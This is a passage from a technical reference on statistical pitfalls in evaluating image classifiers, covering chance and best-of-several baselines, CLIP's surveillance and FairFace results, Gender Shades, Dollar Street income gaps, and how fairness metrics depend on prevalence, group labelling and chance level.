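*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2017) argues that accuracy is a poor statistic for detecting whether two classes differ. With 40 samples, accuracy can take only about 40 values, so a test's false-alarm rate falls short of the 5% allowed. In the table above, the threshold has to be 15 correct answers out of 20, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, because a threshold of 14 would raise the rate to 5.8%. In the paper's simulations, tests that directly compared the averages of the two classes found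 real differences more often than tests based on accuracy. This is a good reason not to treat a non-significant accuracy as proof that the images contain no useful information. This weakness matters less when the goal is to measure how well a particular classifier performs, since a direct comparison of the classes doesn't measure that.

### The best of several attempts

Researchers often try several prompts or settings and report the best result. Comparing that result with the average guesser is unfair, because the best of several guessers also scores above average. Yauney and Mimno propose comparing the best of t attempts with the best of t uniform guessers.

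The calculation starts with F(k), the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n items right. The best of t independent guessers gets at most k right only if all of them do, which has the probability F(k)^t. Subtracting the same expression for k − 1 gives the probability that the best score is exactly k:

P(best score = k) = F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t

expected best accuracy = (1/n) × sum over k of k × P(best score = k)

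With one attempt, the chance baseline is the ordinary 1/m for m classes. For the best of ten prompts on 100 two-class items, it is 57.5%. Test size matters more than the number of attempts. With 1,000 items, the baseline is still below 57.5% after 10,000 attempts.

The expected best accuracy is an average, so the best of ten guessers will often exceed it. A significance test uses the probability that the best guesser gets at least k right, which is 1 − F(k − 1)^t. A score of 59 out of 100 has a p-value of 4.4% for a single attempt but 36% for the best of ten. The best of ten needs 64 correct answers to be significant at the 5% level.

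Yauney and Mimno tested the stronger baseline on six language models with about seven billion parameters, heavily compressed to make the tasks harder. The models answered multiple-choice questions from 16 tasks, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt. For each of the 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples, the researchers tried up to 200 choices of examples and kept the best score. That score was above the ordinary baseline in 255 cases, but in 56 of these (22%) it was below the stronger baseline. Four of the 16 tasks accounted for 44 of the 56.

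The share was much lower in a reanalysis of published results, at 3.3% and 6.0% for two sets of experiments that tested ten prompts each, and 9.8% for one that tested 320 templates on tasks with 1,000 items. The 22% comes from a deliberately difficult setting with weak models, small tests and many attempts, so it isn't an estimate of how many published results are spurious.

They also checked how well each baseline predicts whether a chosen prompt will beat guessing on new items. The ordinary baseline was right 82% of the time and the stronger one 79%. This difference may not mean the ordinary baseline is better, because 73% of the chosen prompts did beat guessing, so always predicting success would have been right that often. The ordinary baseline made many false predictions of success. The stronger one made fewer, but it also rejected some prompts that worked.

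The formula treats the attempts as independent, but different prompts for the same model often produce similar answers. The best of several similar guessers tends to score lower than the best of several independent ones, so the baseline is probably somewhat too strict. This baseline applies only to the images used to choose the prompt. If a researcher then tests the chosen prompt once on a different set of images, the ordinary baseline is correct for that set.

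For zero-shot image classifiers, the attempts are usually different wordings of the labels. Trying 80 wordings barely changes the chance level on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, but it can change the level a lot on a test with two labels and 100 images.

### CLIP on surveillance images

The 2021 paper on CLIP shows how much a score can depend on the options. Radford and colleagues tested the model on 515 images from surveillance cameras. They wrote captions for the main content of each image, such as an empty parking lot or a school campus, and gave CLIP at least six to choose from. It was correct on 91.8% of the images. Guessing uniformly at random would have scored 16.7% on average with six options, and lower with more options.

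They then added at least one caption close to the correct one. For a car park with a white car, the extra caption might mention a red car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the close caption for 40.7% of the images.

The two percentages for the second test add up to 91.8%, exactly the accuracy in the first, so CLIP seems to have recognised the general scene as often as before and then had trouble with the detail. A model that recognised the scene 91.8% of the time and chose at random between the correct and the close caption would score 45.9%. CLIP's 51.1% is far above the 14.3% expected from uniform guessing among seven options, but only about five points above this second baseline.

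When CLIP chose either the correct caption or a close one, it chose the correct one 55.7% of the time. If the roughly 470 images were independent, the standard error for a random guesser would be 2.3 points, and 55.7% would be significantly above 50%. However, the images came from only 12 video sequences, and images from the same video tend to look alike. If the results within a video had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error would rise to about 5 points, and the difference could easily be chance. Some images may also have had several close captions, in which case a guesser would score below 50%. The test therefore shows that CLIP recognised the scenes but gives little evidence that it could tell the details apart.

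A further test had only two options and covered small features, such as whether a person was standing in the corner. Radford and colleagues describe the results as near random, without giving a score. On 515 independent images, a classifier would need 277 correct answers (53.8%) to be significantly better than random guessing. If most of the images had no person in the corner, a classifier that always answered "no" would score much higher than 53.8%, so balanced accuracy would have been the better measure.

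### White and non-White faces in CLIP's race test

Radford and colleagues also tested how well CLIP assigned faces in the FairFace dataset to seven race categories (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino). Zero-shot CLIP was right on 58.3% of the faces labelled White and 91.3% of all the others. The labels record crowd workers' judgments of the photographs, not how the people describe themselves.

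The chance level depends on which labels CLIP could choose from, and the evidence on this conflicts. In a footnote, Radford and colleagues say that FairFace's own model, which they use for comparison, distinguishes only White from non-White instead of using finer categories. This suggests that CLIP did use finer ones. The Hugging Face copy of OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP says that the tests used FairFace's race categories by default, with an average accuracy of about 93%. But that figure matches a different version of CLIP, with a classifier trained on FairFace, which got 93.4% of the White faces and 92.8% of the others right. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) describes many of the same experiments but omits these accuracies. According to *CLIP FairFace Classification*, a set of notes on an attempt to reproduce the tests, the exact prompts are unknown.

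*Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) reports zero-shot CLIP's accuracy with all seven race categories and with the two Asian categories merged. *VariFace* (2024) reports CLIP's accuracy with four categories on RFW, a dataset with equal numbers of Caucasian, Asian, Indian and African faces. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) also uses four categories, on computer-generated faces. It drops Middle Eastern and Latino because classifiers often confuse them with other categories.

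| Race labels | CLIP's accuracy | Uniform guessing | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 64.2% | 14.3% | 0.58 |
| Six | 70.7% | 16.7% | 0.65 |
| Four (RFW) | 92.6% | 25% | 0.90 |
| Four (generated faces) | 95.3% | 25% | 0.94 |

CLIP's 91.3% accuracy on non-White faces would be surprisingly high if it had to choose among seven categories. A choice among four labels would explain that figure but not the 58.3% on White faces, since CLIP recognised 97.1% of the Caucasian faces in RFW. The researchers most likely scored the test as a two-way decision between White and non-White. CLIP may have chosen between those two labels, or among the seven categories with any non-White answer counted as correct for any non-White face.

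The chance level for each group depends on whether CLIP chose between two labels or among seven that were then scored as two. With two labels, a uniform guesser gets 50% of each group right. With seven, it gets 14.3% of the White faces and 85.7% of the non-White faces right, because six of the seven labels count as non-White. CLIP's 91.3% on non-White faces would then be only 5.6 points above chance. Balanced accuracy has a chance level of 50% either way, and CLIP's was (58.3 + 91.3) / 2, or 74.8%.

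The majority baseline depends on the class shares. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, describe their seven categories as well balanced. If they were exactly equal, 85.7% of the faces would be non-White, and always answering "non-White" would score 85.7%. CLIP's overall accuracy would be:

(1/7) × 58.3% + (6/7) × 91.3% = 86.6%

That is less than one point above the majority baseline. If a fifth of the faces were White, the baseline would be 80% and CLIP would score 84.7%. If the categories were equal in size, about 53% of the faces that CLIP classified as White would have that label, just above the 50% that a two-way classifier needs to beat the majority baseline.

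CLIP was clearly using the images, though. It labeled 58.3% of the White faces White but only 8.7% of the others, a difference that guessing without looking at the images would not produce. If the categories were equal in size, its kappa would be 0.48, well above the chance value of 0 but far below the perfect score of 1.

The 33-point gap could arise because CLIP favours the other answer, rather than because White faces are harder for it to recognise. In a two-way decision, a model that favours one answer is more accurate on that class and less accurate on the other. Lowering the similarity score needed for the answer "White" would raise accuracy on White faces and reduce it on the rest. The 58.3% and 91.3% accuracies reflect one balance between the two classes, and in zero-shot classification that balance depends on how the labels are worded.

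The comparison with FairFace's own model is also uncertain. Radford and colleagues list its accuracy as 93.7% on White faces and 75.4% on non-White faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo give the same figures, but a note to their table says that they used four labels (White, Black, Asian and Indian), not two. If the note is right, CLIP had an easier task, which may explain part of its 16-point lead on non-White faces. The tests of CLIP and its successors later in this reference cover its other FairFace results.

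### Why one in a thousand is too easy

Uniform guessing is a weak baseline when there are many classes, because almost any model beats it. On the ImageNet validation set, a uniform guesser gets 50 of the 50,000 images right on average, and a model needs only 63 correct answers, or 0.13%, to be significantly better.

Suppose a model can tell dogs from everything else but has no other ability. It guesses at random among ImageNet's 120 dog breeds when shown a dog, and gets 50 of the 6,000 dogs right on average. It guesses among the 880 other classes for the remaining images and gets another 50 right. Its expected total of 100 is twice the chance level and highly statistically significant, even though the model can't tell one breed from another.

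The same calculation works for any number of families of related classes. If the classes are all the same size, a model that always recognises the family but guesses within it has an expected accuracy of:

number of families / number of classes

The 161 families of similar-looking classes that Peychev and colleagues used cover most ImageNet classes. If 160 families covered all 1,000 classes, a model that always identified the right family and then guessed at random within it would score 16%, compared with 0.1% for guessing at random among all the classes. The 16% is therefore a more useful baseline for a test of fine distinctions.

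Dividing a score by the chance level can make a drop in accuracy look like an improvement. Radford and colleagues asked CLIP to name celebrities in photographs. Its accuracy was 59.2% with 100 possible names, 43.3% with 1,000 and 42.2% with 2,000. As multiples of chance, these scores rise from 59 to 433 to 844. Rescaling them so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1 gives 0.59, 0.43 and 0.42, almost the same as the accuracies, because the chance levels are so small. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 names halved the chance level but lowered accuracy by only about one point, probably because most of the additional names were easy to rule out.

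A tester can make chance a demanding baseline by having the model choose between the correct label and that of a similar-looking class, such as another breed of dog. Uniform guessing then gives 50% accuracy, and recognizing that the picture shows a dog doesn't help. A pair of ImageNet classes has 100 validation images in total, so a model needs 59 correct answers to do significantly better than guessing. Pooling many pairs gives a more precise result.

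For a CLIP-type model, this test requires no new predictions. The tester only has to check whether the correct label has a higher similarity to the image than the lookalike label does. A model that answers in words needs a new question for each pair.

The tester should choose the pairs before looking at the model's answers. If each image's correct label were paired with the wrong label the model rated highest, a CLIP-type model would get the same images right as it does with all 1,000 labels. A model much better than guessing could then score below 50%.

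The two labels also have to exclude each other. If both are usually correct for the same picture, as with "sunglass" and "sunglasses", even a model that recognized every object perfectly might score only 50%. A score near 50% on "frying pan" and "wok", which rarely overlap, would mean that the model can't distinguish them.

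## Measuring gaps between demographic groups

Sampling noise and chance levels affect scores for demographic groups in the same way as scores for classes. With groups, someone also has to decide which images belong to which group. The groups usually differ in what their images show, too, which can create a gap in scores even when the classifier works equally well for everyone.

### Gender Shades

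In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled faces as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers merged the lightest three types into "lighter" and the other three into "darker", because a rating from a photograph can easily be off by one.

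The table gives the percentage of people whose gender each service got right in April and May 2017.

| Service | Everyone (1,270) | Darker women (271) | Darker men (318) | Lighter women (296) | Lighter men (385) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7 | 79.2 | 94.0 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Face++ | 90.0 | 65.5 | 99.3 | 94.0 | 99.2 |
| IBM | 87.9 | 65.3 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 99.7 |

Gender is the class here and skin tone is the group, so each of the last four columns gives the recall of one class within one group. The paper calls these figures "positive predictive value", which normally means precision, but the group sizes show that they are recall. Microsoft's accuracy was 89.3% on women and 87.1% on darker faces, but only 79.2% on darker women, which can't be seen when the results are split by gender or skin tone alone. Darker women were 21% of the people but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors,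 depending on the service.

For Microsoft, IBM and Face++, the difference in accuracy between lighter and darker women is at least seven standard errors, which is too large for noise to explain. A general tendency to answer "male" for darker faces isn't enough to explain it either, because that would have raised accuracy on darker men. Microsoft and IBM were less accurate on darker men than on lighter men. Face++ was about 99% accurate on both groups of men but 28.5 points less accurate on darker women than on lighter women.

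The overall score also depends on the mix of people in the test. In IJB-A, a US government face benchmark, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. With that mix and the same accuracy for each group, Microsoft's overall score would have been 97.8% instead of 93.7%.

The African photographs overall had lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, because its photographs were of good quality and showed people with a wide range of skin tones. Microsoft's error rate there was 23.8% for darker women and zero for everyone else. There were only about 27 lighter women, so their true error rate could be as high as 12%, which is still well below 23.8%.

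This makes image quality an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, but it doesn't show that skin tone itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that face shape or ways of presenting gender may vary with skin tone, and that the services' training data may have included too few examples of some face shapes or presentations. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) later supported the explanation based on gender presentation for a different model, CLIP, which often got people's gender wrong when their hairstyle didn't fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair.

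The figures for the three services are now out of date. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* that audits of this kind led to better performance in face analysis.

### Household income and geography

DeVries, Misra and colleagues looked for similar gaps in the recognition of household objects in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). They used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each household's country and monthly income. They removed abstract classes such as "most loved item", which left 117.

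"Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?" (2019) tested five commercial services and one network trained on public data on photos of household items. Annotators counted an image as correct if any of the system's first five answers matched the label. Average accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500, and all six systems were less accurate for poorer households. Average accuracy was also about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

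DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes of the gap. The photographs in common training sets come disproportionately from North America and Europe, and their collectors usually searched for them with English words. Searching for "wedding" in Hindi returns quite different pictures from searching in English. Objects can also appear in unfamiliar places, as when a toothbrush is photographed in a home without a bathroom. All the annotators lived in the United States, which could have affected their judgments, although the researchers think the effect was very small.

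The gap was still large in 2025. *DINOv3* (2025) compares its vision model, which was trained without labels, with two earlier models of the same type on Dollar Street. The table shows the three models' scores in percent. The last column, calculated from these scores, is the low-income error rate divided by the high-income error rate.

| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Europe | Error ratio |
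|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 83.3 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 3.3 |

Whether the income gap narrowed from SEERv2 to DINOv3 depends on how it is measured. The difference in accuracy between the richest and poorest households shrank from 26.9 to 21.3 points, but the ratio of the poorest households' error rate to the richest's rose from 3.0 to 3.3.

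*STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict model performance on unfamiliar data, reports that better models gain more accuracy on images from the higher-income households in Dollar Street. In the table above, the low-income group gained more. The two results come from different models, and *STAMP* used only 1,600 images with a narrower range of incomes, from $210 to $1,841 a month. Both show that a gap remains, but the evidence on whether it is closing is mixed.

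Some of the gap comes from the labels. Dollar Street groups its photographs by topic, so a clay pot that keeps food cool can be labeled "refrigerator" and a straw mat "bed". In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used language models to name the object in each photograph and compared it with the topic. On average, 38% of the photographs in a topic didn't match it.

Nwatu and colleagues then replaced the topic names with descriptions of what the objects are for, such as "object that provides a place to sleep". This narrowed the gap in recall between richer and poorer households by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2. However, CLIP's overall recall fell, partly because it retrieved the wrong objects for some descriptions, such as plates for things that clean dishes. Combining the topic name with the description worked better, raising recall for poorer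 households and lowering it only slightly for richer ones.

### What the gap measures compare

The studies above mostly compare accuracy, but there are other ways to measure a gap. Most of them treat each class as a yes-or-no decision, for example whether to give an image the label "handbag". Each group then has its own recall, the share of images with a handbag that get the label, and its own false-positive rate, the share of images without a handbag that get the label anyway. Evaluators can compare groups in several ways:

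- The recall difference shows whether the classifier misses handbags more often in one group.
- The false-positive difference shows whether it wrongly reports handbags more often in one group.
- The difference in assignment rates shows whether one group's images get the label more often, rightly or wrongly. When there is no difference, the classifier satisfies demographic parity.
- Equalised odds requires both the recall difference and the false-positive difference to be zero.

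Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds. In symbols, it requires two equations to hold for groups A and B:

P(label | class present, A) = P(label | class present, B)

P(label | class absent, A) = P(label | class absent, B)

Equal opportunity requires only the first equation. It is meant for cases where the label brings a benefit, such as a loan for someone who would pay it back. For a harmful label, such as "criminal", the second equation matters more because it covers the people who get the label wrongly.

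Demographic parity requires a classifier to assign a label at the same rate in each group. Hardt and colleagues argue against using it as a test of fairness. If handbags are more common in one group's photographs, a perfect classifier fails the test. A poor classifier can pass by labelling the right images in one group and random images in the other, as long as the rates match. The assignment rate is still useful for labels that shouldn't apply to anyone, such as insults, because every use of such a label is an error.

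A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds. In a task with only two classes, such as the one in *Gender Shades*, equalised odds requires the recall of each class to be the same in every group. Kärkkäinen and Joo formulate it this way for gender classification across races. Face++ had nearly equal recall across groups for men, but not for women. It labelled about 31% of the darker faces "female", although 46% of them were women.

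Kärkkäinen and Joo also propose measuring the largest gap as the logarithm of the ratio of the highest group accuracy to the lowest. For Microsoft's accuracies of 99.3% on lighter faces and 87.1% on darker ones, this gives 0.13, which looks small even though the error rates, 0.7% and 12.9%, differ by a factor of about 18.

None of these measures can identify the cause of a gap. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different causes can produce exactly the same counts for each combination of label, answer and group, even when people might consider some of those situations fair and others unfair.

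### How prevalence changes the measures

Precision is the share of the images labelled "handbag" that really show one. Hall and colleagues explain why it can differ between groups even when the classifier makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates in both. Suppose a share α of a group's images shows the class. The classifier correctly labels a share α × recall of all the group's images, and wrongly labels a share (1 − α) × false-positive rate. Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

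precision = α × recall / [α × recall + (1 − α) × false-positive rate]

Accuracy counts the correct labels plus the images that correctly went without one:

accuracy = α × recall + (1 − α) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Both formulas contain the prevalence α. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 in two groups of 1,000 images each, but half of the images in group A show a handbag and a tenth of the images in group B do.

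| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a handbag | 500 | 100 |
| Recall | 400 of 500 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| False-positive rate | 25 of 500 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Assignment rate | 425 of 1,000 (42.5%) | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) |
| Precision | 400 of 425 (94%) | 80 of 125 (64%) |
| Accuracy | 875 of 1,000 (87.5%) | 935 of 1,000 (93.5%) |

The classifier satisfies equalised odds, yet its precision is 30 points higher in group A and its accuracy is 6 points higher in group B. Which group it appears to work better for therefore depends on which of these two metrics is used.

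Accuracy also reveals little about a rare class, as with the foxes in the first example. If recall in group B fell from 80% to 40%, accuracy would drop by only 4 points.

Average precision depends on prevalence too. It is popular because it doesn't require a cut-off for assigning a label. To calculate it, the evaluator ranks the images by the classifier's score, goes down the list, and records the precision up to that point each time an image of the class appears. Average precision is the mean of these values.

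Suppose a group has four images, which the classifier ranks in the order handbag, no handbag, handbag, no handbag. Precision is 1/1 at the first handbag and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. A second group has the same images, but with nine copies of each one without a handbag, so the prevalence of handbags is 10% instead of 50%. The second handbag is now in eleventh place, where precision is 2/11, and average precision falls to 0.59 even though the classifier gives each kind of image the same score as before. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random image with a handbag ranks above a random one without, is 0.75 in both groups.

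Hall and colleagues argue that evaluators should either compare recall and false-positive rates or give every group the same prevalence before comparing precision. This makes sense for most image datasets, where prevalence depends on how someone collected the pictures. But if handbags really are rarer in one group's photographs, a larger share of the handbag labels that its users see will be wrong. This difference in precision is real for those users, even though it isn't caused by the classifier being worse at recognising handbags.

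Equal prevalence doesn't guarantee equal recall. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will generally have different recall or false-positive rates across groups if the images of a class differ between them. Giving the model the group as an input can also create a gap. If handbags are rare in one group, the model should require stronger evidence before assigning the label there, which lowers both recall and the false-positive rate. A gap therefore doesn't prove that someone could have built a better model from the same data, even though the model still misses more in one group.

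### Gaps that changed with the test procedure

Hall and colleagues ran two case studies to see how much such choices matter in practice. In each, they revised a procedure from earlier research.

| | First case study | Second case study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | CLIP (ViT-B/32), zero-shot | ViT and TResNet, trained on ImageNet-22K |
| Images | Visual Genome and COCO | Dollar Street |
| Groups | Images of men and images of women | Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas |
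| Baseline procedure | At least 50 images per group for each object, prevalence left as it was | All objects, prevalence left as it was |
| Revised procedure | Stricter group labels, one image with the object for every five without | At least 30 images per group, one image with the object for every four without |

The revised ratios give every group a prevalence of about 17% in the first study and 20% in the second. ImageNet-22K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Visual Genome and COCO contain images of everyday scenes in which people have labelled many objects.

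In the first study, the baseline procedure showed higher average precision on images of women for objects such as "umbrella", "dress" and "hair". With equal prevalence, these gaps shrank or disappeared. For "earring" and "helmet", the gap reversed.

The average over all objects changed as well. The baseline procedure showed no significant difference between men and women on either dataset, but the revised one showed that CLIP did better on images of men. Equalizing prevalence can remove a gap, but it can also reveal one when a classifier ranks images less well for the group in which the objects are more common. Without that correction, the higher prevalence raises the group's average precision and hides the weaker ranking.

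Recall and false-positive rates changed much less when the researchers equalised prevalence, as the formulas predict. They were more sensitive to how the researchers assigned images to the two groups. One reason may be that these measures need a cut-off for each label. Hall and colleagues used a fifth of the images to choose each cut-off, picking the value that gave the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Removing images can move the cut-off and so change both rates.

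In the second study, the gaps between continents shrank for many objects in both networks. The comparison between the networks also changed. For "bookcase", the network with the larger gap under the baseline procedure had the smaller gap under the revised procedure.

Many of the largest gaps in the baseline results came from very few images. For example, there was one photograph of a musical instrument from Africa and seven from Europe, and two of dishwashers from Africa and four from Asia. The minimum of 30 images removes such cases but still leaves a lot of noise. If recall is 80% in both groups and each group has 30 images of the object, the difference in recall has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

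The networks could only output ImageNet classes, so the researchers had to match the Dollar Street labels to them. One existing list, which uses the larger set of ImageNet classes, matched "parking lots" to "garage". Another, which uses the 1,000 standard classes, matched it to "parking meter". ViT's gap for Africa was larger with the second list.

Hall and colleagues then looked at the photographs behind the gaps that remained. Images of men with the label "base" often showed a baseball base, while images of women more often showed the bottom of an object. About 30% of the Asian photographs of showers showed a bucket or basin, compared with fewer than 5% of the European ones. Equalizing prevalence between the groups can't correct for this, because the same word refers to different things in each group. It also leaves other differences in place, such as how often a tie appears with a suit.

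Discarding images to equalise prevalence makes the results noisier. To compare precision without discarding images, an evaluator can measure each group's recall and false-positive rate on all its images, then use the same prevalence α in the precision formula for each group. In the handbag example, precision at a prevalence of 20% would be 80% in both groups.

### How images get their group labels

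All these measures require a group label for each image. For income and country, a household's own records are usually enough. Researchers have used several methods to label gender, race and skin tone, and these can give different labels for the same person.

Kärkkäinen and Joo asked three crowd workers to judge the race, gender and age group of each face in FairFace, so the labels record perceived attributes rather than self-reported ones. They accepted any answer that at least two workers gave. If all three disagreed, three more workers judged the face, and the researchers dropped it if the new workers couldn't agree either. A model trained on these labels then flagged doubtful cases for another check.

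Hall and colleagues had no gender labels, so they inferred them from words such as "woman" and "father" in the existing captions and object labels. This caused several problems:

- Annotators sometimes mention gender only when it surprises them, writing "female doctor" for a woman but just "doctor" for a man.
- In Visual Genome, annotators often called a large and a small animal "mother" and "child". After the researchers removed such terms, the gap for "bear" shrank.
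- Some people were so small in the picture that their gender was hard to see. The revised procedure required at least one labelled person to fill 5% of the image.
- An image that shows both men and women doesn't belong to either group. The researchers left such images out, so their results don't apply to mixed scenes.

FHIBE, a dataset that Xiang and colleagues presented in 2025, relies mostly on self-reported information. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who gave their own pronouns, ancestry, age and skin type. The researchers chose pronouns because they are less sensitive than gender identity, and ancestry because racial categories vary between countries.

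Self-reported labels are better for finding out whether a system fails people who identify with a particular group. Perceived labels can be more relevant to how a system reacts to appearance, since the picture is its only input. Perceived labels are risky when the group is also what the model predicts. If annotators and the model both label a man with long hair as a woman, the test counts the model's error as a correct answer.

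Errors in group labels can also make a gap look smaller. Suppose a classifier's recall is 90% in one group and 70% in another, and a tenth of the images labeled as each group actually belong to the other. If the labeling errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors, the measured recalls will be 88% and 72%, a gap of 16 points instead of 20.

Researchers disagree about whether to group people by race or skin tone. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type because people of the same race can have very different skin tones, and because cameras are often set up for lighter skin. Kärkkäinen and Joo preferred race because lighting changes how skin looks in a photograph, and because skin colour doesn't distinguish groups such as East Asian and White people. Skin tone is better for investigating a problem with exposure, but a poor substitute for race or ancestry when the problem could involve other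 facial features.

### The cost of crossing groups

Combining demographic attributes can reveal larger gaps, but it leaves fewer images in each group, which makes the accuracy estimates less precise. *Gender Shades* found its largest gap by combining gender with skin tone. Crossing age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin type divides the FHIBE images into 1,234 groups. The largest has 1,129 images, but the median is 9 and some groups have only one. With nine independent images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 13 percentage points.

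Xiang and colleagues report that the largest gaps appear between groups that combine several attributes. Noise alone would produce part of this, as it does for the worst of many classes. In looking for the best and worst groups, they therefore considered only those with at least ten people and applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of comparisons. The minimum group size makes the reported gaps more reliable but leaves the smallest groups untested. Older people and people with darker skin or African ancestry appeared more often among the worst groups, but the pattern varied between models.

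More detailed labels can also help explain a gap. Models that detect people in images were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on FACET, another fairness benchmark. Xiang and colleagues found that the accuracy of one of these models depended on how much of the body was visible. Among FHIBE images that showed most of the body, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone.

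Collecting enough images for every combination is expensive. Xiang and colleagues paid an average of $10.75 per image and kept only about a third of the 28,703 images they collected. At that price, fifty images for each of the 1,234 groups, or 61,700 in total, would cost about $660,000 even if none were rejected. It is cheaper to choose a few combinations in advance, based on what is likely to go wrong, and collect enough images for those.

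## Why a small gap can mean a weak model

A classifier can have a small accuracy gap between groups because it works well for all of them or because it hardly works for any of them. To tell which, readers also need each group's accuracy and the chance level.

### Gaps near chance and near 100%

A classifier that guesses without using the image has the same expected recall for a class in every group. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that random and constant classifiers perfectly satisfy equalised odds (equal recall and equal false-positive rates across groups), as does an error-free classifier.

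Between these extremes, average accuracy limits how large the gap can be. Suppose a two-way test has two groups of equal size, and the classifier does no worse than 50% in either. Then:

largest possible gap = 2 × the smaller of (average − 50%) and (100% − average)

If a two-class model scores at least 50%, or chance level, on each class, an average accuracy of 52% allows a gap of at most 4 points between the classes. An average of 75% allows up to 50 points, and 98% allows at most 4 again. A weak model's gap can therefore grow as the model improves, simply because the maximum possible gap grows.

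Large comparisons have found that more accurate models can have either larger or smaller gaps. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, tested how evenly models predicted sex across the race groups in FairFace. The more accurate models had larger gaps among more than 100 zero-shot CLIP models, but smaller gaps in recall and equalised odds among more than 900 models trained on labelled images. The limited room for a gap near chance probably does not fully explain the zero-shot result, because most of those models were far above chance on this task.

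The gap between groups can also be small because a model gives an unwanted answer almost every time. *FairLens* (2026) tested whether models assign a role or status to people when the picture gives no basis for it. LLaMA-3.2-Vision did this 99.0% of the time, and its rates for different demographic groups differed by only 0.7 points, the smallest gap of any model tested. When the average is 99.0%, the rates for two groups of equal size can differ by at most 2 points.

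A model that nearly always gives the same answer can still have a large accuracy gap between groups, because its accuracy depends on how often that answer is correct in each group. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, asked models whether people in CelebA portraits had wavy hair. LLaVA-1.6 34B scored 97.4 out of 100 on equalised odds, while a network trained on the task scored 81.9. But LLaVA's accuracy was only 44.8%, compared with 86.6% for the trained network, and it differed by 20.8 points between men and women, compared with 6.8 for the trained network. This would be expected if LLaVA gave most pictures the same answer and wavy hair was more common in one group.

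In another of their tests, models had to decide whether a person's face was visible, as it was in about 33% of the images. A version of CLIP modified to reduce bias scored 99.75 on equalised odds. Its accuracy was 33.3%, about what it would get by always answering "yes" and about half what it would get by always answering "no".

### The same gap at different accuracies

A five-point gap in accuracy means five more errors per 100 images, however high or low the accuracy is. Its relative size depends on whether one compares errors or skill above chance (accuracy minus the chance level). The table shows three five-point gaps on a two-class task.

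| Accuracy in the two groups | Errors, worse group / better group | Skill above chance, better group / worse group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | 45 / 40 = 1.13 | 10 / 5 = 2.00 |
| 77.5% and 72.5% | 27.5 / 22.5 = 1.22 | 27.5 / 22.5 = 1.22 |
| 95% and 90% | 10 / 5 = 2.00 | 45 / 40 = 1.13 |

At 60% and 55%, the classifier has twice as much skill in one group as in the other, although the error rates are similar. At 95% and 90%, skill is similar, but the error rate is twice as high in the worse-served group. Only the ratios between the groups' skill and error rates distinguish these cases. Subtracting scores doesn't, even after rescaling them so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, because the five-point difference becomes 0.10 in all three rows.

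### Face verification by multimodal models

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on this task. They showed each model two faces and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to belong to the same person. They excluded one model that gave only two different scores.

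A threshold turns these scores into decisions. A false match is accepting a pair of images that show different people, and a false non-match is rejecting a pair that shows the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. It is 0% for a perfect system and 50% for random guessing.

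To compare groups, the researchers used one threshold for everyone and calculated each group's false match rate. They summarised the inequality between these rates with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

Gini = sum of |rate of group i − rate of group j| over all i and j / (2 × number of groups × sum of the rates)

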